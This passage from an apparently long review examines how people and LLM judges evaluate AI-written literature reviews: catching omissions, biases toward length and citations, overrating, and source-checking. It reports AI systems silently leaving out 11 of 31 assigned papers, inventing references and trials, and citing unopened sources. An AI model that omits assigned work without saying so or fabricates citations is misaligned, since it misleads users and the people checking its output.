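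An expert's opinion is harder to check than a list. The experts in LitReview Arena usually agreed about coverage, but a visibly longer reference list could have produced some of that agreement. Hwang and colleagues had experts rate coverage out of five, which shows roughly how much an expert thinks is missing but not what. Asking the expert to name each missing work or finding and explain which conclusion it would change is more useful, because another person can then look it up and decide whether the omission matters. This also helps separate real gaps from an expert's preference for their own school of thought.

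### How often people notice omissions

In the most relevant study, Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each. They consider this only indicative for clinical notes, because the task and texts differed.

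It is even weaker evidence about long research reports. A physician can read a whole message at once and knows from experience what a reply to a patient should contain. An evaluator of a literature review may need to know hundreds of papers, so omissions are probably harder to notice and the similar rates may not hold for these reviews. But someone assigned to assess a report may look harder than a physician working through messages. There seems to be no comparable figure for long reports.

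To test whether evaluators notice omissions, researchers could delete known points from good reports and count how many evaluators notice. Deleting a point completely is hard because long texts repeat themselves. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove single facts from clinical notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the researchers' checks. A research report may repeat a finding in its summary, a table and its conclusion, so anyone running this test would have to find and remove every mention.

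The number of omissions that evaluators find also depends on their standard. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits by people in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-written clinical notes. Their companion study, *One note in three* (2026), used a stricter panel of AI models to decide which suspected errors were real. The panel confirmed 6.1% of suspected omissions and 24.6% of suspected fabrications. If the panel had confirmed both at the higher rate, omissions would have been the most common type of error. A count of omissions is therefore hard to interpret without the evaluators' rule for what the text should have included.

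Language models can help find omissions, but asking one whether anything is missing works badly. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an LLM judge a consultation transcript and tested whether they scored a flawed note below the correct one. The judges did so 79–94% of the time when the flawed note had added or altered content, but only 50–63% of the time when it was missing a fact. Guessing would give 50%. Of the versions that scored notes, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. When another prompt told the model to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. That prompt also let the model reason for longer, which may explain some of the improvement.

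This supports making a list first, but nobody has shown that the same change helps human evaluators as much. A research question also has no equivalent of the consultation transcript, which contains every fact that could belong in the note.

Other tests also found that AI models catch errors more reliably than omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models corrected answer keys that contained planted mistakes. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model restored 37.5%, but it also suggested more than five unnecessary additions for each key that was already correct. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. If an AI reviewer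 reports no gaps, that is weak evidence that a report is complete.

### What several versions of one review left out

Lahlou and colleagues compared six AI-assisted versions of their review and found kinds of omission that counting papers or topics misses. Claude wrote Review A from the 31 papers it had selected, and Review B from the 31 the researchers had selected. The researchers edited B to make Review C, and further exchanges with Claude produced three more. The comparison covers one topic, and the researchers judged their own edits without blinding, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens.

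Review B left out 11 of its 31 assigned papers without warning. Comparing the assigned list with the references would have revealed this quickly, but one researcher needed eight hours to identify the gaps and add the missing papers. These and other edits lengthened the review from about 1,500 words to 3,300. The researchers' 1,500-word limit may partly explain the omissions, so a fair checklist has to suit the length requested.

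A review can also cite a paper but omit its findings. Review A described one study as identifying how learning networks help sustainable farming spread, but didn't report what the study found. An evaluator who checked only the reference list would count this paper as covered. Evaluators should therefore look for the result itself, ideally with the figure or example that supports it.

Contrary evidence and context need a separate search, because an answer that includes 19 of 20 relevant facts has 95% coverage even if the missing fact contradicts its conclusion. Review B correctly reported that nature conservation provided less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms, and used this to question whether market-based approaches could work. But it left out that the cited paper gave those figures while discussing how essential the subsidies had been. A reader could find this omission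 by searching the cited paper for evidence against the conclusion, as when checking for smoothed claims. Finding contrary studies that the report doesn't cite requires searching beyond its sources.

Claims that research is lacking are easier to check than omissions, because they appear in the text. Review A called for work on power relations and the experiences of poorer countries. Review B, written from different papers in the same collection, showed that researchers had already studied these subjects extensively. A quick search for work on a supposed gap can reveal both a false claim and the literature the report missed.

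The reviews also failed to distinguish strong studies from weak ones. A report can cover every point on a checklist and still mislead if it gives a small, poorly designed study the same weight as a large, careful one. The evaluator can check whether the report explains the methods of the studies behind its main conclusions and how much confidence those studies deserve.

A report should also state the limits of its search, such as the dates, languages and databases it covered. Lahlou and colleagues warn that AI searches tend to miss books, older works and papers behind paywalls. If the report states such limits, readers know where to look for more and won't assume that the search was complete. But stating a limit doesn't excuse leaving out sources the question required.

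Filling gaps can create new errors. When Claude revised the review to address weaknesses it had listed itself, the new version was far more political and introduced themes, such as gender, that the papers had barely discussed. Lahlou had to ask for a more moderate version. After a system adds missing material, the evaluator needs to check again that the sources support the text.

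## How length, polish and citations affect lay readers and experts

Evaluators who can't check every claim, or list everything a report should contain, may judge it by its length, how smoothly it reads and how many sources it cites. These surface features often accompany real quality. A longer answer may cover more ground, and one with many citations may come from a more thorough search. Researchers therefore have to work out whether readers prefer a report for its surface features or for the quality that often accompanies them.

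### Estimating the effect of one feature

Most of the evidence comes from pairwise comparisons. To study surface features, researchers take the Bradley–Terry method, which LitReview Arena used, and add a term for each feature:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (b_A − b_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

P is the chance that a reader prefers answer A, and b_A and b_B are the logarithms of the two systems' strengths. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length. Researchers usually measure it in standard deviations, so that 1 is a typical difference for that set of answers. Each γ is a coefficient, fitted to the votes, that measures how strongly the feature goes with winning. If γ for citations is 0.2, a lead of one standard deviation in citations multiplies A's odds by e^0.2, or 1.22. Against an otherwise equal answer, A's chance rises from 50% to 55%.

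A regression that includes several features estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant, which can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose that a standard deviation of extra length adds 0.40 to the log-odds on the left of the formula, and a standard deviation of extra citations subtracts 0.10. Longer answers usually have more citations, so suppose the differences in length and citations correlate at 0.7. A regression that includes citations but not length will give citations a coefficient of about −0.10 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.18, so readers would appear to like extra citations when they actually dislike them.

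A regression can control only for what the researchers measured. If accurate answers also tend to have more citations, and nobody measured accuracy, the estimated effect of citations will partly reflect accuracy. The coefficients therefore show which features are associated with winning, not which ones cause it. To test for a cause, researchers can show randomly chosen groups of readers the same text with different citations.

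### What public users and researchers preferred

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public between March and May 2025. Each user asked a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems that could search the web, and voted for the better one. The answers had clickable citations and were fairly short, averaging 168 words for factual questions and 393 for requests for analysis.

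Users tended to prefer longer answers (a coefficient of 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). These coefficients appear to come from separate regressions, so part of the citation effect may be due to length. More citations may also reflect a deeper search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its comparisons on its larger search setting, which also produced more citations, and 57.6% on the medium one.

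Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations against the cited pages. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant citations, while contradictory citations had no significant effect. They conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may respond to the mere presence of a citation.

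This is a reasonable interpretation, but the figures don't prove it. The regression used the number of citations of each kind, and a long answer with many claims tends to have more of both. Any mistakes the model made in labelling the citations would also bring the two coefficients closer together. Many of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related subject, or pages that said something slightly different from the claim, so a user would have had to open the page to notice the problem.

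The type of source mattered less than the number. With the number of citations held constant, answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media won slightly more often (0.057 to 0.073), and those that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often (−0.071). Some rejected answers used broad Wikipedia articles for questions that needed current news. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 1,534 of the same comparisons in which both answers cited news. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the news outlets was significantly associated with users' choices. But the systems rarely cited low-quality outlets, so users had few chances to reject them.

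Researchers seemed more discerning. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gathered more than 20,000 votes on a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. The first 102 voters were graduate students with at least two peer-reviewed publications each, and they had an hour of training before voting. Both systems in a comparison wrote from the same set of up to 30 retrieved passages. Another model then removed bold text and bullet points and put the citations into one format.

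The table gives the coefficients from the two platforms. Each percentage is the chance that an answer one standard deviation higher on the given feature beats an otherwise equal answer.

| An answer with more of this feature | Public users | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%) |
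| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

(For the researchers, "irrelevant" also includes contradictory citations.)

The clearest difference is in the third row, where the sign changes. The researchers' result is based on 3,000 votes, and a language model again labelled the citations. When the researchers judged the same pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. This shows that their preferences were stable, but they could still be biased.

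### The 2026 reanalysis

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, leaving out ties and pairs in which both answers were bad. They put five features into one regression and let the effects vary between subjects, question types and pairs of systems, so that one unusual group would be less likely to produce the overall result.

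They applied a similar but simpler analysis to 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions. A pool of 31 PhD-level annotators judged the comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed for each standard deviation by which it led on a feature, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
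| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.05) |
| Variety of sources | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content the other answer lacks | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |
| Older cited papers | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) | – |
| Mismatches between text and reference list | – | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |

The negative effect of citations is easy to misread, because it holds variety constant. Hou and colleagues measure variety by entropy:

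variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a variety of 2. If it cites each of them twice, it has eight citations but its variety is still 2. If it cites eight papers once each, its variety is 3. The figure of −3.5 points therefore mainly concerns answers that cite the same sources repeatedly. An answer that adds new sources loses something for the extra citations but gains something for variety.

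The reanalysis also lowers the estimated effect of length. The original SciArena coefficient of 0.141 implies that a longer answer gains about 3.5 points. With content and citations held constant, the estimate is −1.2 points, and the confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about one point. The researchers who voted may have been rewarding what the longer answers added. In a separate review of 200 votes, Zhao and colleagues noted that answers from o3, then the top-ranked system, explained the cited papers in more detail and covered more points, both of which often make an answer longer.

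ResearchQA shows the opposite pattern, with a very large effect for length and none for extra content. This may be partly because all 169 comparisons were between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression did not control for which model wrote each answer. If one model usually wrote longer answers and annotators preferred it for some other reason, that preference would appear as an effect of length. The sample is also small, but the result is still a good reason not to conclude that experts in general are indifferent to length.

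Hou and colleagues warn that all these figures are correlations. Repeated citations might make an answer tiresome to read, or weaker answers might repeat their citations more often.

Four LLM judges also compared the same pairs. On SciArena, three of the four favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points per standard deviation, whereas the researchers showed no significant preference. On ResearchQA, people marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, but the LLM judges didn't react as strongly.

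### Why the public and researchers might differ

Expertise is the obvious explanation, since a researcher may recognise a cited paper from its authors and year and know without opening it that it has little to do with the claim. But none of these studies showed the same answers to both lay readers and experts, so they can't separate the effect of expertise from that of other differences between the platforms. Search Arena's users weren't necessarily lay readers, since anyone could vote and some may have asked about their own field. It's also unclear how many of SciArena's voters were deep experts on a given question.

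Three expert annotators reviewed 100 of the Search Arena comparisons and agreed with the original users on 68% of those without a tie. Miroyan and colleagues use this to show that users weren't voting at random. They could have learned more about the effects of length and citations by checking whether the experts disagreed mostly when the user had picked the longer or more heavily cited answer.

Voters on both platforms could open the sources, so access alone explains little. It matters whether they did, but neither study reports this. The researchers may have opened more sources, or needed to open fewer because they already knew the papers.

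The kind of question probably doesn't explain why researchers in SciArena showed less bias than the public in Search Arena. Length mattered least there for factual questions (0.156), and the number of citations mattered most for analysis. SciArena's questions are mostly about concepts, recent progress and open problems, which are closer to analysis than to looking up a fact. If the kind of question were the main cause, the researchers should have shown more bias.

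The answers also differed. SciArena's systems worked from the same passages, so a longer reference list couldn't reflect a deeper search. SciArena removed the formatting, so a longer answer couldn't gain from extra headings and lists. Both differences would make length and citations appear less influential, even if the voters were equally susceptible to them.

The length coefficients, 0.334 for Search Arena and 0.141 for SciArena, aren't directly comparable because each is per standard deviation of length in its own set of answers. If a standard deviation were 200 words on Search Arena and 85 on SciArena, the same preference for each extra word would produce coefficients of about 0.33 and 0.14. The difference in units can't explain why irrelevant citations made the public more likely to prefer an answer but researchers less likely to, because changing units doesn't reverse a coefficient's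 sign. That reversal is the best evidence that the researchers were more sensitive to whether a citation was sound, although the training and the shared passages may have contributed to it.

### Citations assigned at random

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, varied the number of citations independently of the quality of the text. They recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each person asked ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some of those who saw citations, these pointed to relevant web pages, and for others, to pages found for other people's questions.

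| Citations per answer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

Citations raised trust by only about 0.4 points, and five citations raised it no more than one did. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the public simply likes more citations, though one may look like enough in a three-sentence answer.

Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones, but most participants had no way to notice that the sources were irrelevant. The citations appeared as bare numbers, so relevant and random ones looked the same unless a participant hovered over a number to see the web address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%).

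For the average rating to drop by 0.27, participants who inspected the citations would have had to lower their ratings by nearly three points, if no one else lowered theirs. But when participants inspected random citations, the answers still averaged 7.55. Trust also did not fall significantly on the questions that followed an inspection. Much of the difference may therefore come from chance differences between the people in the two groups.

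The published analysis makes such differences look more certain than they are, because it treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten. If ratings from the same person correlated at 0.3, the standard errors should be about √(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 1.9 times as large. The overall benefit of citations would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random citations wouldn't be.

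Ding and colleagues also state that random citations raised trust compared with no citations. In their regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 over no citations, and random citations scored 0.27 lower than relevant ones, which leaves random citations ahead of none by about 0.13. Based on the group sizes, the standard error of that difference is at least 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether random citations are better than none.

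People who inspected a citation gave lower ratings than those who didn't. The researchers expected this because, in theory, people don't monitor sources they trust. But participants chose whether to look, so the experiment can't establish whether checking caused their doubts or resulted from them. The check was also very limited, since it revealed the page's address but not whether the page supported the answer.

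### Accurate text and fluent false text

Polish is harder to study, because rewriting a clumsy passage often changes its meaning. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely made up) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers excluded anyone who claimed expert knowledge of the subjects. The false summaries were as fluent as the true ones and included inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Each person rated one summary with no label, one marked as AI-generated, and one beside a panel showing how many of its claims had support.

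| What readers saw | False summaries | True summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "AI-generated" label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a label, readers rated the false summaries slightly higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.43). Zhang and colleagues conclude that readers couldn't distinguish truth from fabrication in this condition. A non-significant result can't establish that, because data compatible with no difference may also be compatible with a difference large enough to matter.

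The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.63 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.7 to +0.7. Readers might rate false text up to about 1.7 points above true text, or true text up to about 0.7 points above false text. If they really rated true text a full point higher, an experiment with this standard error would detect the difference only about a third of the time. To show that readers can't tell the difference, the researchers would need to choose the smallest gap that matters, such as half a point, and show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. Even if the observed gap were zero, that would take about six times as many readers.

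A bigger problem is that the true and false summaries covered different topics. Among the unlabelled summaries, the only true one was about quantum computing, and the false ones were about silk and matcha tea. Lay readers may find a true statement about quantum computers less believable than a false one about tea, even if they are good at telling true from false texts on the same topic. A sound comparison would randomly assign readers to the true or false version of each summary.

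The experiment also can't show that fluency caused readers to believe false text, because every summary was fluent. Testing that would require a clumsily written version of each summary with the same claims. Two participants did say, though, that they relied on how well the text was written or how it flowed. The evidence on layout is similarly thin. Miroyan and colleagues found that users on a general chat platform leaned towards a version of Gemini without web search for text-editing tasks, and that its answers used more lists and headings, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

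The panel had by far the largest effect, but the researchers had set it to be right every time. Readers evidently believed it, and a wrong panel might have misled them just as strongly. This is a practical concern because, when the team tested an automatic version on 200 AI answers, the part of its score that measured the amount of supporting evidence identified false answers no better than chance.

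### The review of eye biomarkers

*Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-expert readers "struggled to distinguish" a literature review by OpenAI's Deep Research from a conventional one. In early 2025, the researchers asked four AI tools to review research on signs of general disease in the eye. They chose Deep Research for closer assessment because its reviews were the most convincing.

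Non-experts read the AI text, but the researchers asked them only for an overall impression and apparently did not test whether they could identify it as AI-written. The paper doesn't give the number of readers, mention a human review for comparison or report how often anyone guessed correctly. One reviewer praised the text for explaining a complex subject smoothly, which suggests that it was readable. Hack and colleagues' study provides much better evidence on this question because it asked urologists to identify AI-written abstracts, though these readers were specialists and the texts were short.

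The experts also found the review readable and generally sound, and one thought that a mid-ranking journal would probably accept it. But they found references to articles that didn't exist and descriptions of trials that never took place. The review also wrongly claimed that no AI device in the field had regulatory approval. Ong and colleagues report that these errors seemed harmless to the non-experts. The two groups could therefore agree that the review read well but disagree about whether to believe it, although Ong and colleagues don't report how many errors each group noticed.

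### From short answers to long reports

None of the votes or trust ratings in these studies were for full deep-research reports. SciArena left out deep-research agents because of usage limits and because it had no way to connect them. Its answers are the closest to such reports because they draw on several papers, but they are still far shorter than a survey.

The results for length are the least likely to apply to longer reports. The regressions assume that each additional standard deviation of length has the same effect, but Hou and colleagues point out that readers may welcome extra length only up to a point. A preference for 400 words over 200 is very weak evidence that someone would prefer 20,000 words to 10,000.

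The closest evidence is a small user study by Zhao and colleagues, in which four researchers spent an hour with each of several tools. The participants said the longer reports from OpenAI and Gemini sometimes had more useful information for exploratory questions but were too long for simpler ones. One wanted only two or three key papers and preferred a shorter answer. The preferred length may therefore depend on the reader's purpose, but this evidence is weak because the participants knew which tool they were using and Zhao and colleagues had built one of the tools.

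The result that five citations work no better than one also can't apply directly to a report, because one source may be enough for three sentences but not for a whole report. An agent called Manus cited almost 300 papers in its review of eye biomarkers, but Ong and colleagues were not impressed. They found that many of the papers were missing from the reference list and that most of the text was short, superficial summaries.

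Citations may also be uneven across a long text. In the OpenAI reviews, unsupported passages became more common towards the end of the longer articles, so a reader who judges by the first few pages could think the whole text is better sourced than it is.

A direct test of whether lay readers and experts respond differently would give both groups the same complete reports, change one feature at a time, and record which sources they opened. Hou and colleagues ran a similar test on their LLM judges, altering the reference lists of ResearchQA answers but leaving the text unchanged. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles reduced the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points.

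Hou and colleagues recommend that studies collecting preferences give evaluators both written criteria for judging citations and tools that show the relevant passage from each source. The passage is likely to help more than the criteria alone, because an evaluator who sees only a number in brackets can't tell a sound citation from a random one.

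## Whether readers overrate reports that look thorough

To show that readers overrate a report, a study needs their rating, an independent measurement of the report's accuracy, support or coverage, and a way to compare the two. A usefulness score of 4.5 out of 5 isn't necessarily too high for a report with 50% citation recall, because usefulness and citation recall are different things.

### A test for overrating

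The simplest way to measure overrating is to have readers estimate a quantity that someone else measures. If readers think the sources support 90% of a report's claims and a careful checker finds that they support only 60%, the readers have overrated its support by 30 percentage points. Researchers can also set a standard in advance, such as no false statements among the main conclusions, and count how often readers accept reports that fail it. Or they can plant errors in randomly chosen copies of a report and see whether those copies get lower ratings.

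The comparison has to include every report, not just the highly rated ones. Suppose sources support 60% of the claims in half of 100 reports and 80% in the other half. Readers' estimates are 20 points too high or too low, equally often.

| Measured support | Readers' estimate | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 25 |
| 60% | 80% | 25 |
| 80% | 60% | 25 |
| 80% | 100% | 25 |

The average estimate is 70%, which matches the average measured support. Among the 50 reports that readers put at 80% or more, the average estimate is 90%, but the average measured support is still 70%. Someone who studied only these reports would find 20 points of overrating, even though readers have no overall tendency to overrate. For the same reason, anecdotes about admired reports that turned out to be bad are weak evidence that readers generally overrate reports.

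*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that an accept-or-reject decision alone doesn't show whether the reviewer could tell good work from bad. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90 of the same 100 reports, of which 80 are sound and 20 flawed. The first accepts 78 sound reports (97.5%) and 12 flawed ones (60%), so flawed reports are less likely to pass. The second accepts 72 sound reports and 18 flawed ones, which is 90% of each and the same result that choosing at random would give on average.

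To attribute overrating to a thorough appearance, researchers have to show that readers overrate thorough-looking reports more than plainer reports of the same quality.

### Ratings and measurements of the same text

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to four early AI search engines and hired 34 crowdworkers to assess the short answers. The workers first rated how fluent and how useful an answer seemed, from 1 to 5, then checked its citations against the cited pages.

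| System, early 2023 | Usefulness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Across four systems, average usefulness and average citation precision have a correlation of −0.96, and Liu and colleagues conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But each system contributes only one pair of averages, so the correlation can't show whether the answers that seemed more helpful within a system had worse citations. The usefulness averages differ by only 0.28 points. The correlation between usefulness and citation recall, calculated from the table, is −0.53, but it is +0.96 without YouChat.

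The researchers' explanation also makes the result less alarming. Systems that copied from their sources had accurate citations but sometimes didn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. The workers were right to find such answers less useful. The study shows that usefulness ratings are a poor guide to whether citations support an answer, but not that people prefer answers because their citations are bad.

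YouChat's results look most like overrating. Workers rated its answers the most useful, although the citations fully supported only 11.1% of the sentences. But many of the other sentences may have been true, and the workers were rating how useful the answers were, not how well the citations supported them. A second rating after the workers had checked the citations would have shown whether they had expected better support.

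In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, readers rated how factual summaries were, so their ratings could be checked against the truth. When the summaries had no labels, readers rated the false ones far too high and the true one far too low. Readers who can't tell whether a text is true may give everything a middling score, which would overrate false texts and underrate true ones even if the readers aren't especially trusting.

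*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with a large sample representative of the US population. Links and citations increased trust in AI search results even when they were wrong or invented. An invented reference adds no support, so the increase was unwarranted. The final level of trust may not have been too high, however, since participants in this experiment trusted AI search less than traditional search on average. Ding and colleagues also reported that random citations raised trust, but their experiment was smaller and their estimate less certain.

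*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured participants' misplaced trust in a model's step-by-step explanations of its judgments by planting errors in some of the explanations. A response counted as misplaced trust if the participant missed the error but rated their trust or agreement at 5 or more.

| Error in the explanation | Misplaced trust when the model's verdict was correct | When it was wrong |
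|---|---|---|
| Omission | 42% | 35% |
| Contradiction | 11% | 14% |
| Invented content | 9% | 12% |

Omissions produced at least about three times as much misplaced trust as the other errors. In the study of physicians reviewing messages to patients, by contrast, the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, possibly because they knew what a reply should contain. An omission may do little harm when the verdict is right, so the 35% is more worrying than the 42%. A research report is much longer than these explanations, so its reader has more to remember and more places to overlook a gap.

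### Full reports

There is much less evidence about complete reports. In Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, physicians were about as satisfied with GPT-o1, which invented most of its citations, as with OpenEvidence, which invented none, but they were rating short clinical answers.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared three AI-written reviews with a benchmark of 102 articles, 18 of which it classed as substantial. Claude cited 79 articles, including all 18 substantial ones. NotebookLM cited 41. Codex cited only 27, but 13 of them were substantial. One reviewer ranked the reviews by how many articles they cited, while the other put Codex first.

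Claude's coverage is less impressive than it looks, because 79 articles picked at random from the 102 would include about 14 of the 18. Codex's 27 would include about five by chance, so including 13 suggests much more selective reading. The first reviewer wasn't necessarily misled by the long reference list, though. Claude's review did cover more of the essential literature, and this reviewer also noted that its length gave it "more opportunities to get it wrong." With two reviewers and three reviews, the study can't show a general tendency either way, but it does show that two people can disagree about the best review without either making a factual error.

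Readers can also overrate a system by crediting it with coverage that came from the person using it. When Ong and colleagues tested deep-research tools on eye biomarkers, the tools were inconsistent about including landmark papers, so the researchers added a shortlist of essential citations to the prompt. A reader who found those papers in the finished review could easily have concluded that the tool had searched well.

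People can also exaggerate the evidence about readers. Wong and colleagues write that non-experts "could hardly distinguish" the OpenAI review from a human one, but Ong and colleagues apparently never tested this. Onweller and colleagues suggest that working links to relevant pages may give users a false sense of trust, but they tested citations, not users.

Claude's review seemed competent to Lahlou and colleagues at first, but when they checked it closely, they found that it lacked depth and reliability. They didn't score it before and after checking, so the size of the change in their opinion is unknown. A larger study could measure this change by asking evaluators to rate a report, giving them the results of a source check, and asking them to rate it again.

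*FARS* (2026) provides part of a suitable design. It recruited experts to review papers written by an automated research system, and it also audited each paper's source files. An audit can reveal problems that are hard to see in the finished text, such as results that can't be reproduced from the files. The same approach would give each research report an expert's rating and an independent count of its errors.

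### How often readers open the sources

Direct evidence is scarce, so many researchers look at whether people check the sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, April 2026) reports on 12 undergraduates who used nine AI systems from mid-2025. The researchers asked them to judge the accuracy of each answer but gave no instructions about references. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates for references, at about 22% and 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with poor references.

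The students' lack of interest in the references is notable because they had been asked to assess accuracy. But the study measured the quality of the references, not whether the answers were true. Many of the questions were on familiar subjects, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, so a student could be satisfied with a correct answer that had a bad reference. The researchers call the user study preliminary.

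*Search Engines in an AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among 21 people with technical expertise, who clicked on about one source per AI answer, compared with about four per Google search. This comparison exaggerates the difference in how carefully they checked sources, because Google users often have to open a page just to find the answer, and the AI systems displayed only 4.3 sources on average.

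In the same study, the researchers asked participants for their opinions on debated subjects, such as whether zoos should exist, then had them enter questions that favoured or opposed those opinions.

| Type of question | Sources hovered over | Sources clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the participant's opinion | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Opposes it | 2.95 | 1.72 |

Participants clicked on more than three times as many sources when the question went against their opinion. Nothing suggests that answers were more reliable when participants agreed with the question, and the systems often gave one-sided answers that matched the question's slant. Readers are therefore most likely to miss an error in a report that confirms what they already think.

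#### A January 2026 experiment on displaying sources

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested whether a different layout would encourage checking. They randomly assigned 372 people to one of four ways of displaying sources and asked them to write a short essay on a policy question with an AI system's help. Everyone had to cite at least four different sources.

| Display | Citations shown by the AI | Times participants opened a source | Citations in the essay |
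|---|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 26.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Card that appears on hovering | 26.4 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| List below the answer | 25.7 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Sidebar beside the text | 26.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

Participants in the hover-card group each cited at least four sources but opened sources only 1.2 times on average, so they hadn't opened most of the sources they cited. Some deep-research agents also cite mostly sources they haven't opened. Like the agents, the participants could see excerpts, because the cards showed each source's title, website and a snippet of text. A snippet may be enough for a simple fact.

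He and Liu found that participants whose source list opened on request opened nearly four times as many sources as those with hover cards, but trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Clicks may therefore not be a good measure of trust in an answer.

The sidebar did seem to help when there were many citations. An LLM scored the essays for critical thinking, and the sidebar group's scores improved relative to the first group's as the number of citations rose. The published coefficients, which are rounded, imply that the sidebar group scored lower when there were few citations and higher when there were more than about 18. Deep-research reports often have more than that. But the number of citations depended partly on what participants asked the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that adding citations caused the improvement.

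#### The Asta logs

The largest set of behavioural data comes from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analyse more than 200,000 queries from users who agreed to share their data between February and August 2025. One of Asta's tools writes reports with citations, and clicking a citation opens a card with supporting excerpts from the cited paper. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% between users' first and fourth queries.

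Asta's other tool lists relevant papers with a short summary of each. Clicks through to those papers fell by 24% over the same period. Haddad and colleagues suggest that users had learned to get enough information from the list. They therefore interpret more clicking in one tool and less in the other as signs that users were learning to use both tools well. Both interpretations are plausible, but the logs can't confirm either because they don't record whether users ended up with correct beliefs.

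In the logs, about half of the report tool's users returned to an earlier report, typically several hours later, so a short observation can miss checking they do later. Users also skipped the introduction in 43% of reports and often read the sections out of order, and someone who needs only one section has no reason to check the citations in the others.

#### Why not clicking isn't necessarily a mistake

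A reader who doesn't click a citation may already know that the claim is true, recognise the cited paper, find the answer in a preview or check the claim elsewhere. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. A log of citation clicks would not include those comparisons. Someone who checks one answer in ten could also truthfully say that they check some of the time, so the survey and the low click rates may both be right.

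Trust and checking may not be closely related. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that people may check a chatbot's answers out of habit, whether or not they doubt them.

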